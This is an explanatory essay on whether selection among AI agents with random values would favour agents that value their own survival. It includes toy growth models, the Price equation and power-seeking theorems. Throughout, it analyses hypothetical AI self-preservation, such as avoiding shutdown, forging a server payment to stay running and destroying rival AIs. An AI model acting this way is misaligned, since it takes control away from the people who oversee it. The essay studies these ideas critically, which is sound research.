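# Evolutionary selection among AI agents with random values, and what the survivors would value

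## What is the argument about selection among AIs with random values?

The argument about selection among AIs with random values is a thought experiment about what AI agents would want after a long period of competition. An AI agent here is a program that pursues goals by acting, for instance by buying computing time or running code, rather than only answering questions. The thought experiment begins with a great many agents with random values. They compete for computing power, money and opportunities to multiply, and some last and spread while others disappear. The usual conclusion is that the survivors would care about their own continued existence and that their other values would be strange to humans.

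The reasoning comes from evolutionary biology, but only from its most abstract part, which applies to anything that varies and gets copied.

### Selection

Selection is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some variants last longer or produce more copies than others. For example, suppose a thousand chain letters are circulating in a town. Some promise luck to anyone who passes them on, and others threaten misfortune to anyone who doesn't. If people forward the threats more often, after a few months most of the letters in circulation will contain threats, even though no individual letter has changed.

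An agent's fitness is the expected number of copies it contributes to the next period, counting itself if it survives. If the recipient of a threatening chain letter typically keeps it and sends out two copies, the letter has a fitness of three. If everyone throws the letter away without copying it, its fitness is zero.

In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles that state the conditions for selection. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) describes them as perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the subject. First, individuals vary in form or behaviour, as when some chain letters make promises and others make threats. Second, the variants differ in fitness, meaning that they survive and reproduce at different rates, as when people forward threats more readily than promises. Third, fitness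 is heritable, so parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that also do so. A copy of a threatening letter, for example, contains the same threat and does about as well as the original. Lewontin restated the principles in 1985, in a passage quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, and called all three necessary and together sufficient.

Lewontin pointed out that the conditions for natural selection don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be inherited through culture as well as genes. The conditions don't require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth are under selection if one divides faster. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the thought experiment's fight over computing power, because AI agents that multiplied faster would come to predominate even if there were enough servers for everyone.

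The conditions also don't require anything in the population to have a mind. Lewontin described experiments by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues on RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information. In a mixture containing a copying enzyme and the right building blocks, a single RNA molecule multiplies, and occasional copying errors produce mutants. One mutant resisted a substance that hinders copying. With that substance in the mixture, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. At those rates, and starting from equal numbers, the mutant would outnumber ordinary RNA by more than 1,400 to one after 41 minutes. Without the substance, both kinds doubled every minute, so the mutant's advantage depended on what the experimenters had put in the mixture.

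### Values

The argument also distinguishes between final and instrumental values, because AI agents, unlike molecules, may want things. A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants only as a means to something else. For a woman taking the bus to see old friends, their company is a final value and her bus ticket is an instrumental one. If the friends decide to come to her house instead, she no longer wants the ticket. Instrumental values can be identified this way because they lapse once the end no longer depends on them.

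Assigning AI agents random values assumes what the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis: intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent agent could in principle have almost any final goal. If intelligence instead brought particular aims with it, capable agents would all start with much the same values, and there would be little variation for selection to act on.

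The AI researcher Yann LeCun has found this same independence reassuring. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his argument that AI systems have not been through natural selection and had no need to evolve a survival instinct, so "intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it". In the thought experiment, intelligence can still serve any goal, but the AI systems do go through natural selection, and the question is what the survivors would value.

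Selection doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis, whatever values it favors, because the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and selection affects which of them are common. For example, white moths remain possible in a sooty wood where birds have eaten nearly all of them. Berglas takes the opposite view in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*.

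### The thought experiment

In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. A large number of AI agents begin with final values that chance has dealt them. One wants to prove theorems, another wants the sea to be warmer, and a third wants to go on running.
2. An agent's values affect what it does with its money and computing power. The agent that wants a warmer sea spends its income on heating water. The agent that wants to go on running spends it on servers and backups.
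3. As a result, some agents last longer than others or produce more copies.
4. A copy has the same values as the agent it came from, perhaps with small errors.
5. After many rounds, the population consists mostly of agents whose values helped their forebears to last and multiply.

Step 1 supplies the variation that Lewontin requires for natural selection, steps 2 and 3 supply the differential fitness, and step 4 supplies the heritability. Survivor values are the values common among the agents that remain at the end.

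Steps 2 and 4 are more questionable than they look. Step 2 assumes that values affect survival or copying, and some won't. If two agents live in exactly the same way, but one prefers theorems about prime numbers and the other prefers theorems about knots, selection can't favor either preference, and luck decides which agent spreads. Step 4 matters because software copies so accurately. In biology, mutations keep supplying new variants. If AI agents copied themselves perfectly, selection could only act on the random values present at the start. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as only a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because, although some spread better than others, they have no source of new variation.

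People who accept step 5 tend to conclude both that the survivors value their own existence and that the survivors' other values are alien. Neither conclusion follows from the five steps alone, and each requires different additional premises.

The conclusion that the survivors value their own existence depends on a further premise, that wanting to exist for its own sake helps an agent persist more than the competing values do. *There is only one goal or drive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the observation that things better at perpetuating themselves tend to do so, and concedes that this is a tautology. It then treats self-perpetuation as the "final goal" of living things and expects the same of AI. But the tautology only describes which things are still around, so it doesn't establish what they want. Chain letters and RNA molecules fit it without having any goals,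 and a folk song can last four hundred years because people enjoy singing it.

The conclusion that the survivors' other values are alien depends on the premise that AIs are selected in a different environment from the one that shaped human values. Humans have one body each, grow old, and raise children slowly, while software can run in several places at once and copy itself in seconds. The conclusion also requires that differences like these lead to different values, and that they aren't outweighed by whatever the two environments share, such as the usefulness of keeping a bargain.

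Because the premises differ, either conclusion could be true without the other. Some agents could care strongly about surviving and otherwise value friendship and fair dealing, much as people do. Others could be indifferent to their own survival and devoted to some pattern of network traffic that happened to correlate with being copied in their ancestors' circumstances.

### Where the idea comes from

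People began speculating about the evolution of machines soon after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The historical chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that in July 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray illustrated natural selection by imagining boats that could breed. The boats would pass their variations to their offspring, people would choose the best sort for each use, and the older designs would die out.

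Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand and later the author of *Erewhon*, took the thought much further in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper on 13 June 1863. He predicted that machines would succeed humanity as the supreme power on earth. His letter lacks the main conclusion of the argument about selection, although readers sometimes treat him as the ancestor of the whole argument. The force that shapes his machines is "subservience to the use of man", which he says has done among machines what natural selection did among plants and animals. This is breeder selection, in which people set the criteria and control what gets copied. His future machines have no ambition, avarice or jealousy, and they are content because human attendants feed and mend them. Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly for as long as they depended on people to reproduce,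 and he allowed that this dependence might one day end. He nevertheless closed by calling for the destruction of every machine.

A closer precursor is "Ye Machine", a talk that the economist Alfred Marshall gave to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867. In a passage quoted in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Marshall imagined a machine that learns, develops instincts and builds others like itself. Its descendants differ slightly from it "owing to accidental circumstances", and those best suited to their surroundings get fuel most easily and stay active longest. This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions, about a century before Lewontin stated them, and no breeder chooses which machines reproduce. It might now be called ecosystem selection, in which whatever persists and spreads in an open environment wins. Marshall was also far more hopeful than most later writers, and suggested that selection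 might give such machines strong powers of sympathy and a moral character. Few people knew of the talk, which did not appear in the scientific literature until 1994.

Butler returned to the subject in *Erewhon* (1872), where the market is the driving force. People put great labour into making machines "breed better and better" because they believe it pays them. The narrator of George Eliot's last book (1879) foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves without any consciousness, in which case the survivors may have no desire to survive.

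The best-known statement of the argument in the current debate is a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He said that if artificial general intelligences are not programmed correctly, then natural selection "will favor those systems that prioritize their own survival above all else". *The Guardian* released the film containing the remark in November 2023, but Boudry and Friederich note that the conversations date from 2016 to 2019. The remark treats selection as a result of bad programming, which implies that good programming would avert it. By July 2023 Sutskever had a different worry. In an interview that *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)* (2023) transcribes, he listed natural selection as a third challenge, which would remain even if researchers solved the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the ends their makers intend) and nobody wished to use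 the systems destructively. His reason was that things change, and that selection acts on ideas and organisations too. He did not support this worry with an argument for how selection would undo well-made values.

The academic dispute also dates from 2023, when Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* applied Lewontin's conditions for natural selection to commercial AI development. Boudry and Friederich have since replied that selection directed by humans need not produce selfish machines.

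No early text found so far assigns the values at random. Marshall comes close with accidental variation, but the variation is in machines' instincts, which stay within a narrow range around those of the parent. Berglas comes closer, describing a population of paperclip-making AIs in which one loses its goal through a random error and goes on to displace the others. But that population begins uniform, and only one random change occurs. A fully random start is best understood as a control. Real developers try to choose their AIs' values, but if nobody chose the initial values, any pattern among the survivors must be due to selection or luck rather than a designer's intentions.

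### How this differs from the claim that any capable AI would protect itself

A better-known argument in AI safety also leads to the conclusion that machines would guard their own existence. An AI can't achieve its goal, whatever it is, once it is switched off, so any AI that can work this out has a reason to avoid being switched off. This is one case of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. Boudry and Friederich distinguish this argument from the one about selection. It needs only one agent, but that agent must be able to reason about means and ends. Selection requires no reasoning, as the RNA example shows, but it does require a population and a good deal of time.

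The two arguments also predict different attitudes to survival. Reasoning about means gives an agent an instrumental interest in its own survival, while selection would give it a final one if the extra premise about wanting to exist holds. For example, an agent that cares only about proving theorems, and values its survival only as a means to that, would have every reason to shut down if it learned on good evidence that a replacement would prove twice as many with the same hardware. An agent that wanted to exist for its own sake would still have a reason to refuse.

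## What happens when AIs with random values compete?

The five steps of the thought experiment contain no quantities, so we can't tell from them which values would win. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an early reply to Hendrycks, called for a model of the kind that biologists and economists routinely build. A simple one needs little more than multiplication. The rates below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI agents. Other rates would produce other winners, so how the results depend on the rates matters most.

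### Survival without copying

A simple example has 1,000 agents that can't copy themselves, of which 990 are indifferent to their own survival and ten value it. In each period, 5% of the indifferent agents disappear, for example because a disk fails or a server bill goes unpaid. The agents that value survival keep backups and pay their bills early, and only 1% of them disappear each period.

After one period, the survival-valuers' share has risen only from 1% to 1.04%. After 100 periods, an average of 5.9 indifferent agents and 3.7 survival-valuers remain, which puts the survival-valuers' share at about 38%. The two groups are about equal in size at around period 111, and after 200 periods survival-valuers make up about 97% of the remaining agents. Their share grows because the indifferent agents disappear faster, since no agent changes its values or copies itself.

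These figures are expected values, meaning averages over many runs. The 97% is a share of only 1.4 agents, and in about 23% of runs no agents survive to period 200. A population of a million with the same starting mix would show the same percentages but have about 1,400 agents left.

Theorists disagree about whether to call this natural selection. The population geneticist George Price held that selection is distinct from reproduction and heredity and can act on collections of inanimate objects, as *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) recounts. The biologist Ford Doolittle has argued that natural selection would occur among potentially immortal things that never reproduce or compete and differ only in how long they last. Godfrey-Smith called selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance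 and purpose in the biosphere*, side with Doolittle. Features that help things last do become more common in such a population, and the longer something has lasted, the more likely it is that its features helped and that it wasn't only lucky. They object only when Doolittle extends this reasoning to the Earth's biosphere, a single thing with no population around it. Similarly, if a single AI has run for years, its age alone is weak evidence that it values survival.

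Godfrey-Smith's objection still has some force. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* explains that without replication and mutation, selection can only sort the variants present at the start, and total variation can only shrink.

### Adding copies

In the next example, agents can copy themselves, and the rates are new. An indifferent agent has a 90% chance of surviving each period and makes 0.10 copies on average. These add up to a growth factor of 1.00, which is the average fitness of the type's members, so the number of indifferent agents holds steady. Survival-valuers have a 99% chance of surviving, but they spend money on backups that they could have spent on copies, so they make only 0.05 copies per period. Their growth factor is 1.04. If the two types start in equal numbers, survival-valuers make up 88% of the population after 50 periods.

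That result, which people usually expect, depends on there being only two types of agent. The population could also include copy-valuing agents and useful agents. Copy-valuing agents want to be numerous, but look after themselves no better than the indifferent ones do. Useful agents care about neither survival nor copying. They want to keep accurate accounts, for example, and buyers who like their work maintain them and run more of them.

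| Type of agent | Chance of lasting | Copies per period | Growth factor | Share after 50 periods, from an equal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.6% |
| Survival-valuing | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.04 | 4.6% |
| Copy-valuing | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 75.8% |
| Useful to buyers | 0.95 | 0.12 | 1.07 | 19.0% |

Agents that value survival outcompete indifferent agents but lose to agents that get copied faster. The agents that value copying win even though each lasts only about ten periods on average, compared with a hundred for an agent that values survival. An agent that already has a 90% chance of surviving each period can add at most 0.10 to its growth factor by improving its survival, but there is no such limit on what it can add by copying itself. An immortal agent that never copied itself would do no better than the indifferent type.

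Survival-valuers can still win when copying is possible. At these rates, copy-valuers need to make more than 0.14 copies per period to outgrow them, and may not manage it if each copy takes a lot of resources. The kind of scarcity also matters. If computing power runs short and the shortage removes the same fraction of every type, the shares are exactly those in the table. But suppose the shortage only prevents copying, because running agents keep their servers and no copy can start until one falls vacant. A population of copy-valuers then stops growing when the shortage has halved its copying rate, since 0.90 plus 0.10 is 1.00. If the shortage halves everyone's copying rate, a few survival-valuers in that population would have a growth factor of 0.99 plus 0.025, or 1.015, and would gradually displace the copy-valuers.

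Equal starting numbers are another simplification, since a random draw might produce some values far more often than others. In the unrestricted case, starting out rare delays a type's success but doesn't prevent it. If copy-valuers started out a thousand times rarer than survival-valuers, they would overtake them after about 123 periods. How many years that takes depends on the length of a period. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model lineages of AI systems that depend partly on people to reproduce, and they define a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. If each period is one such generation, copy-valuers would take between 31 and 123 years to overtake survival-valuers. Programs that could copy themselves without a new round of training could go through the same number of periods much faster.

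The useful agents' place in the table depends on what buyers do. Marginal Revolution predicted that people would reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least for a while, and Lo and Zhao calculate when pleasing people helps an AI multiply. In their model, an AI that serves people gives up a fraction *c* of the resources it could have used for copying. People hand out rewards worth a fraction *B* of an AI's normal output of copies. A helpful AI gets the reward with probability *s*, and an unhelpful one gets it by mistake with probability 1 − *s*. Ignoring breakdowns, helpful AIs multiply faster if (2*s* − 1)*B* is greater than *c*. For example, if helping takes 20% of an AI's resources and the reward is worth 50% of its normal output of copies, people must direct the reward correctly more than 70% of the time. If they can't tell helpful AIs from unhelpful ones at all, *s* is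 one half, and no reward is large enough. Making humanity richer in general doesn't give helpful AIs an advantage either, because rival lineages share the benefit without giving up any resources.

### The Price equation

Price found a general way of writing down such changes. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives the commonly published form:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

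Here z is any measurable property of an agent, z̄ is its average across the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one period to the next. Fitness is w, and average fitness is w̄. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the effect of selection and measures how much fitness and the property vary together. It is positive if agents with more of the property tend to be fitter and negative if they tend to be less fit. In the last term, Δz is the change in z from an agent to its descendants, and E is an average over the population that gives fitter agents more weight. This term covers everything other than selection, including values that change in copying.

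To follow a single value, let z be 1 for agents that have it and 0 for all others, as in *The Price equation program* (2018). The average of z is then the value's share of the population. In the first period of the four-type example, mean fitness is the average of the four growth factors, 1.0525. Survival-valuers, at 1.04, are below the mean, so the covariance is negative (−0.003125). The last term is zero because the copies are exact. Dividing by 1.0525 gives a change of about −0.003, so the survival-valuers' share falls from 25% to 24.7%. When their only rivals were indifferent agents, mean fitness was 1.02, and the same growth factor of 1.04 raised their share from 50% to 51% in the first period. The survival-valuers behave identically in both cases, so the difference comes from their competitors.

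The useful agents' growth factor of 1.07 is above the mean at first, so their share rises from 25% to 28.3% by period 15. By then the copy-valuers have become common enough to push the mean past 1.07, and the useful agents' share starts to fall. *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) explains that the averages alone don't contain enough information to apply the equation to later periods. Anyone using it therefore has to recalculate it in each period from the full list of types.

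The equation also covers the example without copying. Fitness in that example is the chance of lasting, so the covariance is nonzero only if some things last longer than others. *From episodes to populations* makes the same point about persistence in general.

If z is fitness itself, the result is Fisher's fundamental theorem, which Ronald Fisher published in 1930. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives a form that suits the example, in which, without mutation, mean fitness rises each period by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.00137 at the start of the four-type example, so mean fitness rises from 1.0525 to 1.0538. Since variance is never negative, mean fitness can't fall, and it climbs until only the fittest type present is left, at 1.10. The agents become less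 durable on average even as mean fitness rises. The share that disappears each period grows from 6.5% at the start to 8.6% after 50 periods, because the careless copy-valuers have become so common.

Anyone who expects survival-valuing AIs to take over has to show that valuing survival goes with above-average fitness among the AIs actually competing, and that their copies keep the value. The Price equation makes these requirements clear, though it can't be used to predict how fit a survival-valuing AI would be. Some critics consider the equation empty. Frank quotes a book by Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield that calls it the mathematical equivalent of a tautology. Van Veelen and colleagues also call it a tautology, and compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice always to score one more goal than the opponent. Frank believes he was the first to use the phrase "mathematical tautology"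 for the equation, and he meant no criticism, since much of mathematics consists of putting the same thing in a more useful form.

### Limits on what selection can do

Selection can only act on values that are already in the population or that arise later. Without the copy-valuers in the example, the useful agents would win, making up 78% of the population after 50 periods. If values are drawn at random and each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wanting to be copied, a population of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of starting with no such agents.

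Even the fittest value can die out by chance while few agents hold it. Suppose a single copy-valuing agent has a 90% chance of surviving each period and, independently, a 20% chance of making one copy. Its line has the highest growth factor in the table, but a 44% chance of eventually dying out. A lone survival-valuer's line would grow more slowly, but its chance of dying out is only 19%.

Biologists use the term "drift" for such random changes in a population's make-up. Drift matters most in small populations, and it also determines what happens to values that don't affect fitness, such as the preference for theorems about primes over theorems about knots. If a population has room for only 100 agents, and some prefer primes while others prefer knots, one of the two preferences will eventually disappear by chance.

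*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) shows something similar in simulated populations of AI models. Each model held a set of beliefs, and each belief had a score for how well it did on an alignment test and another for how much good it really did, its true value. Only test performance affected how many descendants a model had. When the two scores were unrelated, the final populations' true value averaged close to zero (−0.028) over 50 runs but varied by about 0.120 from run to run. Some populations ended up with harmful beliefs and others with beneficial ones, depending on which beliefs happened to do well on the test. When the scores matched perfectly, the average true value was 0.398 and the variation fell to 0.057. Test performance was about the same in both cases.

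Selection has less effect on values that are less heritable. *Natural Selection beyond Life?* describes heritability as the fraction of the differences among individuals that stems from differences among their parents. Suppose each agent in the four-type example had only a one-in-ten chance of keeping its values each period, and otherwise drew new ones at random from the previous period's mix. The copy-valuers' share would rise from 25% to 25.1% in the first period, compared with 26.1% under exact inheritance.

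Loss of values in one direction can do more harm. Suppose 2% of the survival-valuers in the earlier population of survival-valuers and indifferent agents, originals and copies alike, become indifferent each period. The two terms of the Price equation then nearly cancel in the first period, with selection contributing 0.0100 and the change in values −0.0104. The survival-valuers settle at 48% of the population instead of approaching 100%. If the loss were 4% each period, they would die out despite being the fitter type. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes a general balance between selection, which improves a trait, and transmission errors, which degrade it.

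Random changes can also keep a population from settling. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users of AI assistants who tend to copy the choices of more successful users. When those choices also occasionally change at random, no single type takes over, and the population keeps fluctuating around a typical mix.

The growth factors in the table are constant, but real ones would vary. Suppose a type doubles in good periods and shrinks to 40% of its size in bad ones, and the two are equally common. Its average growth factor is 1.2, higher than any in the table. But a good period and a bad one together multiply its numbers by 0.8, so it dwindles. Lo and Zhao therefore rank types by the average logarithm of their growth, which accounts for this compounding. This problem arises only when copies share a risk, as when one flaw disables every copy of a model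 at once. If each copy faced the danger independently, some would do well and others badly in every period, and a large population would grow at close to the average rate.

Finally, a high error rate can favor robust types over those that copy themselves fastest. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke and colleagues (2001) studied small self-copying programs that compete in a simulated world. They evolved 40 pairs of populations. Both populations in a pair had the same ancestor and environment, but one mutated four times as often as the other. They then made programs from the two backgrounds compete at different mutation rates. According to the summary in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, the programs that had evolved under frequent mutation won once the rate was high enough, even though they copied themselves more slowly.

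The researchers named this the survival of the flattest. Caltech explained it with a picture in which height stands for the rate of copying. The fast copiers occupy a high, narrow peak, where a small mutation is enough to send their offspring down the side. The slower copiers occupy a lower, broader peak, where most mutations do little harm. The same thing could happen in the four-type example. Suppose copy-valuers work only when finely tuned, and errors ruin 8% of them each period but only 1% of the useful agents. The copy-valuers' growth factor would drop from 1.10 to about 1.01, and the useful agents would pull ahead because theirs would drop only from 1.07 to about 1.06.

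Harris gives a formula for the size of the effect when the peaks are bell-shaped. If a design has ten features that can vary and a typical mutation is a tenth of the peak's width, the population's long-run growth rate is only 61% of the rate at the peak. A population on a peak ten times as wide grows at 95% of the rate at its own peak, so it would win even if that peak were a third lower.

*Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports a related trend in neural networks that copy themselves. Under a high mutation rate, fatal mutations became rarer over time as more robust networks spread. The name "survival of the flattest" can mislead, because the flattest are also the fittest in these conditions. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* recommends counting robustness to mutation as a component of fitness,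 alongside the speed of copying. This robustness would hardly matter for ordinary file copying, which makes very few errors. Retraining can change much more, and so can an AI that designs its own successor, which is the case Harris built his model for.

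## Must an AI value its survival in order to survive?

The survival-valuing agents in the earlier examples last longer because they keep backups and pay their bills early. An agent with a different final value could do the same things. One that wants to prove theorems, for example, might keep backups because a disk failure would stop it from proving any more. Selection can favor one final value over another only if the two lead agents to behave differently in some situation they meet.

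### Survival as a means to other ends

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any system that pursues a goal efficiently will acquire the same few subgoals. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists four: becoming more efficient, keeping its goal from changing, gathering resources that let it do more, and avoiding destruction or shutdown. Nobody has to program these in, since a system that can reason about means and ends would arrive at them by itself.

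Bostrom restated the idea in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's wording. The first is that certain things raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations, and the second is that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue those things.

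If both claims hold for survival, selection has little effect on final values. Omohundro noted that copying also protects an agent, since a copy in a distant place survives a local disaster. Two capable agents, one that wanted accurate accounts and one that wanted a warmer sea, could therefore both adopt whatever mix of backups and copying made them multiply fastest. Their growth factors would be equal, and each would keep its initial share of the population.

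However, survival can be useful to an agent without the agent doing everything it can to survive. Thorstad points out that money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies the same reasoning to survival. Agents have sets of goals, and something that helps with one goal may set back the set as a whole. For example, an agent that wants only to prove theorems would forge a payment for its server to avoid being shut down, but an agent that also wants to deal honestly might accept shutdown instead.

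Most capable agents would protect themselves to some extent for instrumental reasons, but how far they would go depends on what else they value. Selection can act on that difference. For example, where forgery helps agents survive, selection disfavors those that value honesty. But it doesn't favor valuing survival for its own sake, because an agent that cares only about proving theorems would survive just as well.

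### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent lives in a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states and actions that move the agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal agent chooses the actions that bring it the most reward over time. Shutdown is a state that the agent can't leave.

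The proof works by counting. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of four states, including shutdown, and cares only about its long-run average reward. It will settle in the state with the highest reward. Of all the ways to distribute the four rewards among the states, a quarter put the highest reward on shutdown, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other three quarters. It doesn't need to value survival to do this, because the state it most wants is usually one of the other three.

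The full theorem covers more complicated worlds. If one set of options contains a copy of another with the states renamed, then for any reward function at least as many shufflings favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. In the paper, "most" reward functions favor keeping options open in this sense. The original result guarantees only that at least half of the shufflings favor avoiding shutdown. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raised the guarantee to three quarters for a small example world.

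The video game Pac-Man is a more lopsided case, because death leads to a single "game over" state while a living player can settle into thousands of different patterns of movement. Turner and colleagues show that agents maximizing their average reward tend to avoid dying immediately, even though most possible reward functions look nothing like the game's score. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make immediate death the best choice.

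The paper also defines power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state and R(s) is the reward for being there. V\*(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect from that state onward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much weight it gives to later rewards. E is an average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, and the fraction rescales the rest to the range of a single state's reward. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent in the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

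Seeking power in this sense isn't always worthwhile. In one of the paper's examples, one route leads to three possible end states and a more direct route leads to two of them. The longer route gives more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but the direct route is better two thirds of the time.

The theorem applies to agents that choose optimally in finite worlds. Real agents rarely choose optimally, and they usually see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues say they haven't proved that superintelligent AIs will seek power. They only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that such theorems usually assume an agent that maximizes a sum of rewards over time, and that they make substantial assumptions about the choices it faces.

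Thorstad objects that counting the possible rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how that particular agent will behave. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Most rearrangements of his values would favor a crime, because there are many crimes he could commit against her, but that doesn't mean he narrowly escaped becoming a criminal. His upbringing didn't choose among the rearrangements at random, and neither does the training of an AI. The objection is much weaker in the thought experiment, where chance assigns the values. In the four-state example, a quarter of the agents would shut themselves down at the outset, and the other three quarters would stay on even though none of them valued existence for its own sake.

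Another of Thorstad's objections, which is harder to answer, replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does something like counting sheep and from which it can never return. Suppose Dreamland has a hundred states, the agent could instead settle in one of three states outside it, and each of the 103 gets a random reward. The highest reward will be in Dreamland about 97% of the time, so by the same counting argument nearly all the agents should settle there. A sophisticated agent might notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them all similarly, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, including in the original shutdown problem.

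"Random values" therefore has no definite meaning in the thought experiment until someone specifies what the values are drawn from. The share of agents that protect themselves depends on how one describes the possibilities. A draw over detailed states of the world, for example, could produce a different population from a draw over a short list of human-sounding ambitions.

### The cost of wanting something else

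Berglas argues in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* that any goal besides existing is an overhead. If one of many paperclip-making AIs lost its goal, it would displace the others because it would no longer spend resources on paperclips. Berglas compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stand for a long time, but some small disturbance will topple it, and it won't right itself.

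Bostrom made a related argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), that agents putting all their resources into multiplying could crowd out those that put some into the things that make life worth living.

Even a small expense adds up. Suppose every agent earns 10% on its resources each period. One reinvests everything, and another spends a tenth of its earnings on paperclips and so grows by 9%. If they start out equal, the first has about 2.5 times as much as the second after 100 periods, and about 96 times as much after 500. Lo and Zhao use periods of three months to a year, so 500 periods would last between 125 and 500 years. If the agent that reinvests everything started alongside 999 equally wealthy paperclip makers, it would take about 756 periods to match their combined resources.

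Berglas's example has a gap, however. If the paperclip AI protected itself only because it had to keep running to make paperclips, an error that deleted the paperclip goal would also delete its reason for keeping backups. With no reason to do anything, the AI would probably sit idle until its servers were shut off for nonpayment, rather than become a leaner competitor. Berglas avoids this by holding that existence was the AI's real goal all along and so remains when the paperclip goal is deleted, but this assumes what the example is supposed to show.

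*There is only one goal or drive* reaches the same conclusion by noting that an agent must perpetuate itself to pursue any other goal, but can perpetuate itself without pursuing one. This makes survival a precondition of other goals, but not necessarily a final value. People need oxygen for everything they do, for example, but few would call breathing the purpose of their lives.

The argument that other goals divert resources from survival still works if some agents value existing for its own sake from the beginning and use their resources for nothing else. Random assignment could produce a few such agents. Whether they would take over depends on whether agents with other goals really have to divert resources from survival.

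### Waiting

An agent that wants paperclips can put off making them. At 10% growth per period, the resources for one paperclip now would make 1.1 paperclips next period and nearly 13,800 after 100 periods. While it waits, the agent reinvests everything and grows exactly as fast as one that wants only to exist. A commenter on Berglas's post argues more generally that a paperclip maximizer needs no new values to compete, because it will do whatever it can see leads to more paperclips, even if that means acting like a rival for a while.

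Suppose 1,000 agents start with equal resources. One wants only to exist. A hundred want other things but put off spending on them, and the remaining 899 spend a tenth of their earnings on their goals as they go. After 500 periods, the waiting agents own about 91% of all resources, the spenders own 8%, and the agent that wants only to exist owns 0.9%. Selection has strongly favored patience, but nearly all the resources belong to agents that value survival only as a means to other goals.

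Waiting may slow an AI's growth slightly. Another commenter expects a paperclip maximizer to spend resources on guarding its goal against accidental change, and to destroy AIs with competing goals while they are still young. If guarding its goal lowered its growth from 10% to 9.9% per period, a rival that didn't do so would be about 1.6 times as large after 500 periods and 94 times as large after 5,000.

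If errors now and then turned a patient paperclip maximizer without guards into an agent that wanted only to exist, selection wouldn't remove the altered version, because it would grow just as fast. The paperclip goal could gradually disappear, as Berglas predicts. But errors could also give a new goal to an agent that wanted only to exist, and selection wouldn't remove that version either if it pursued the goal patiently. The mix of values would then depend on which errors were more common, whereas the pencil comparison assumes that errors go in only one direction.

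A patient agent also has to stop waiting at some point if its goal is ever to have any effect. An agent that didn't mind delay and could always grow would postpone making paperclips forever. If growth ended because there was no more computing power to buy, it would start making them, and from then on it would have the disadvantage that Berglas describes.

### When waiting fails

Some agents are too impatient to wait. At 10% growth, waiting one more period is worthwhile only if the agent values a paperclip next period at more than about 91% of a paperclip now. Danger has the same effect as impatience. Suppose each period brings a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys all of an agent's copies and resources. Waiting then yields an expected 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 paperclips for each one given up, so even an agent that didn't mind delay would do better to make its paperclips immediately.

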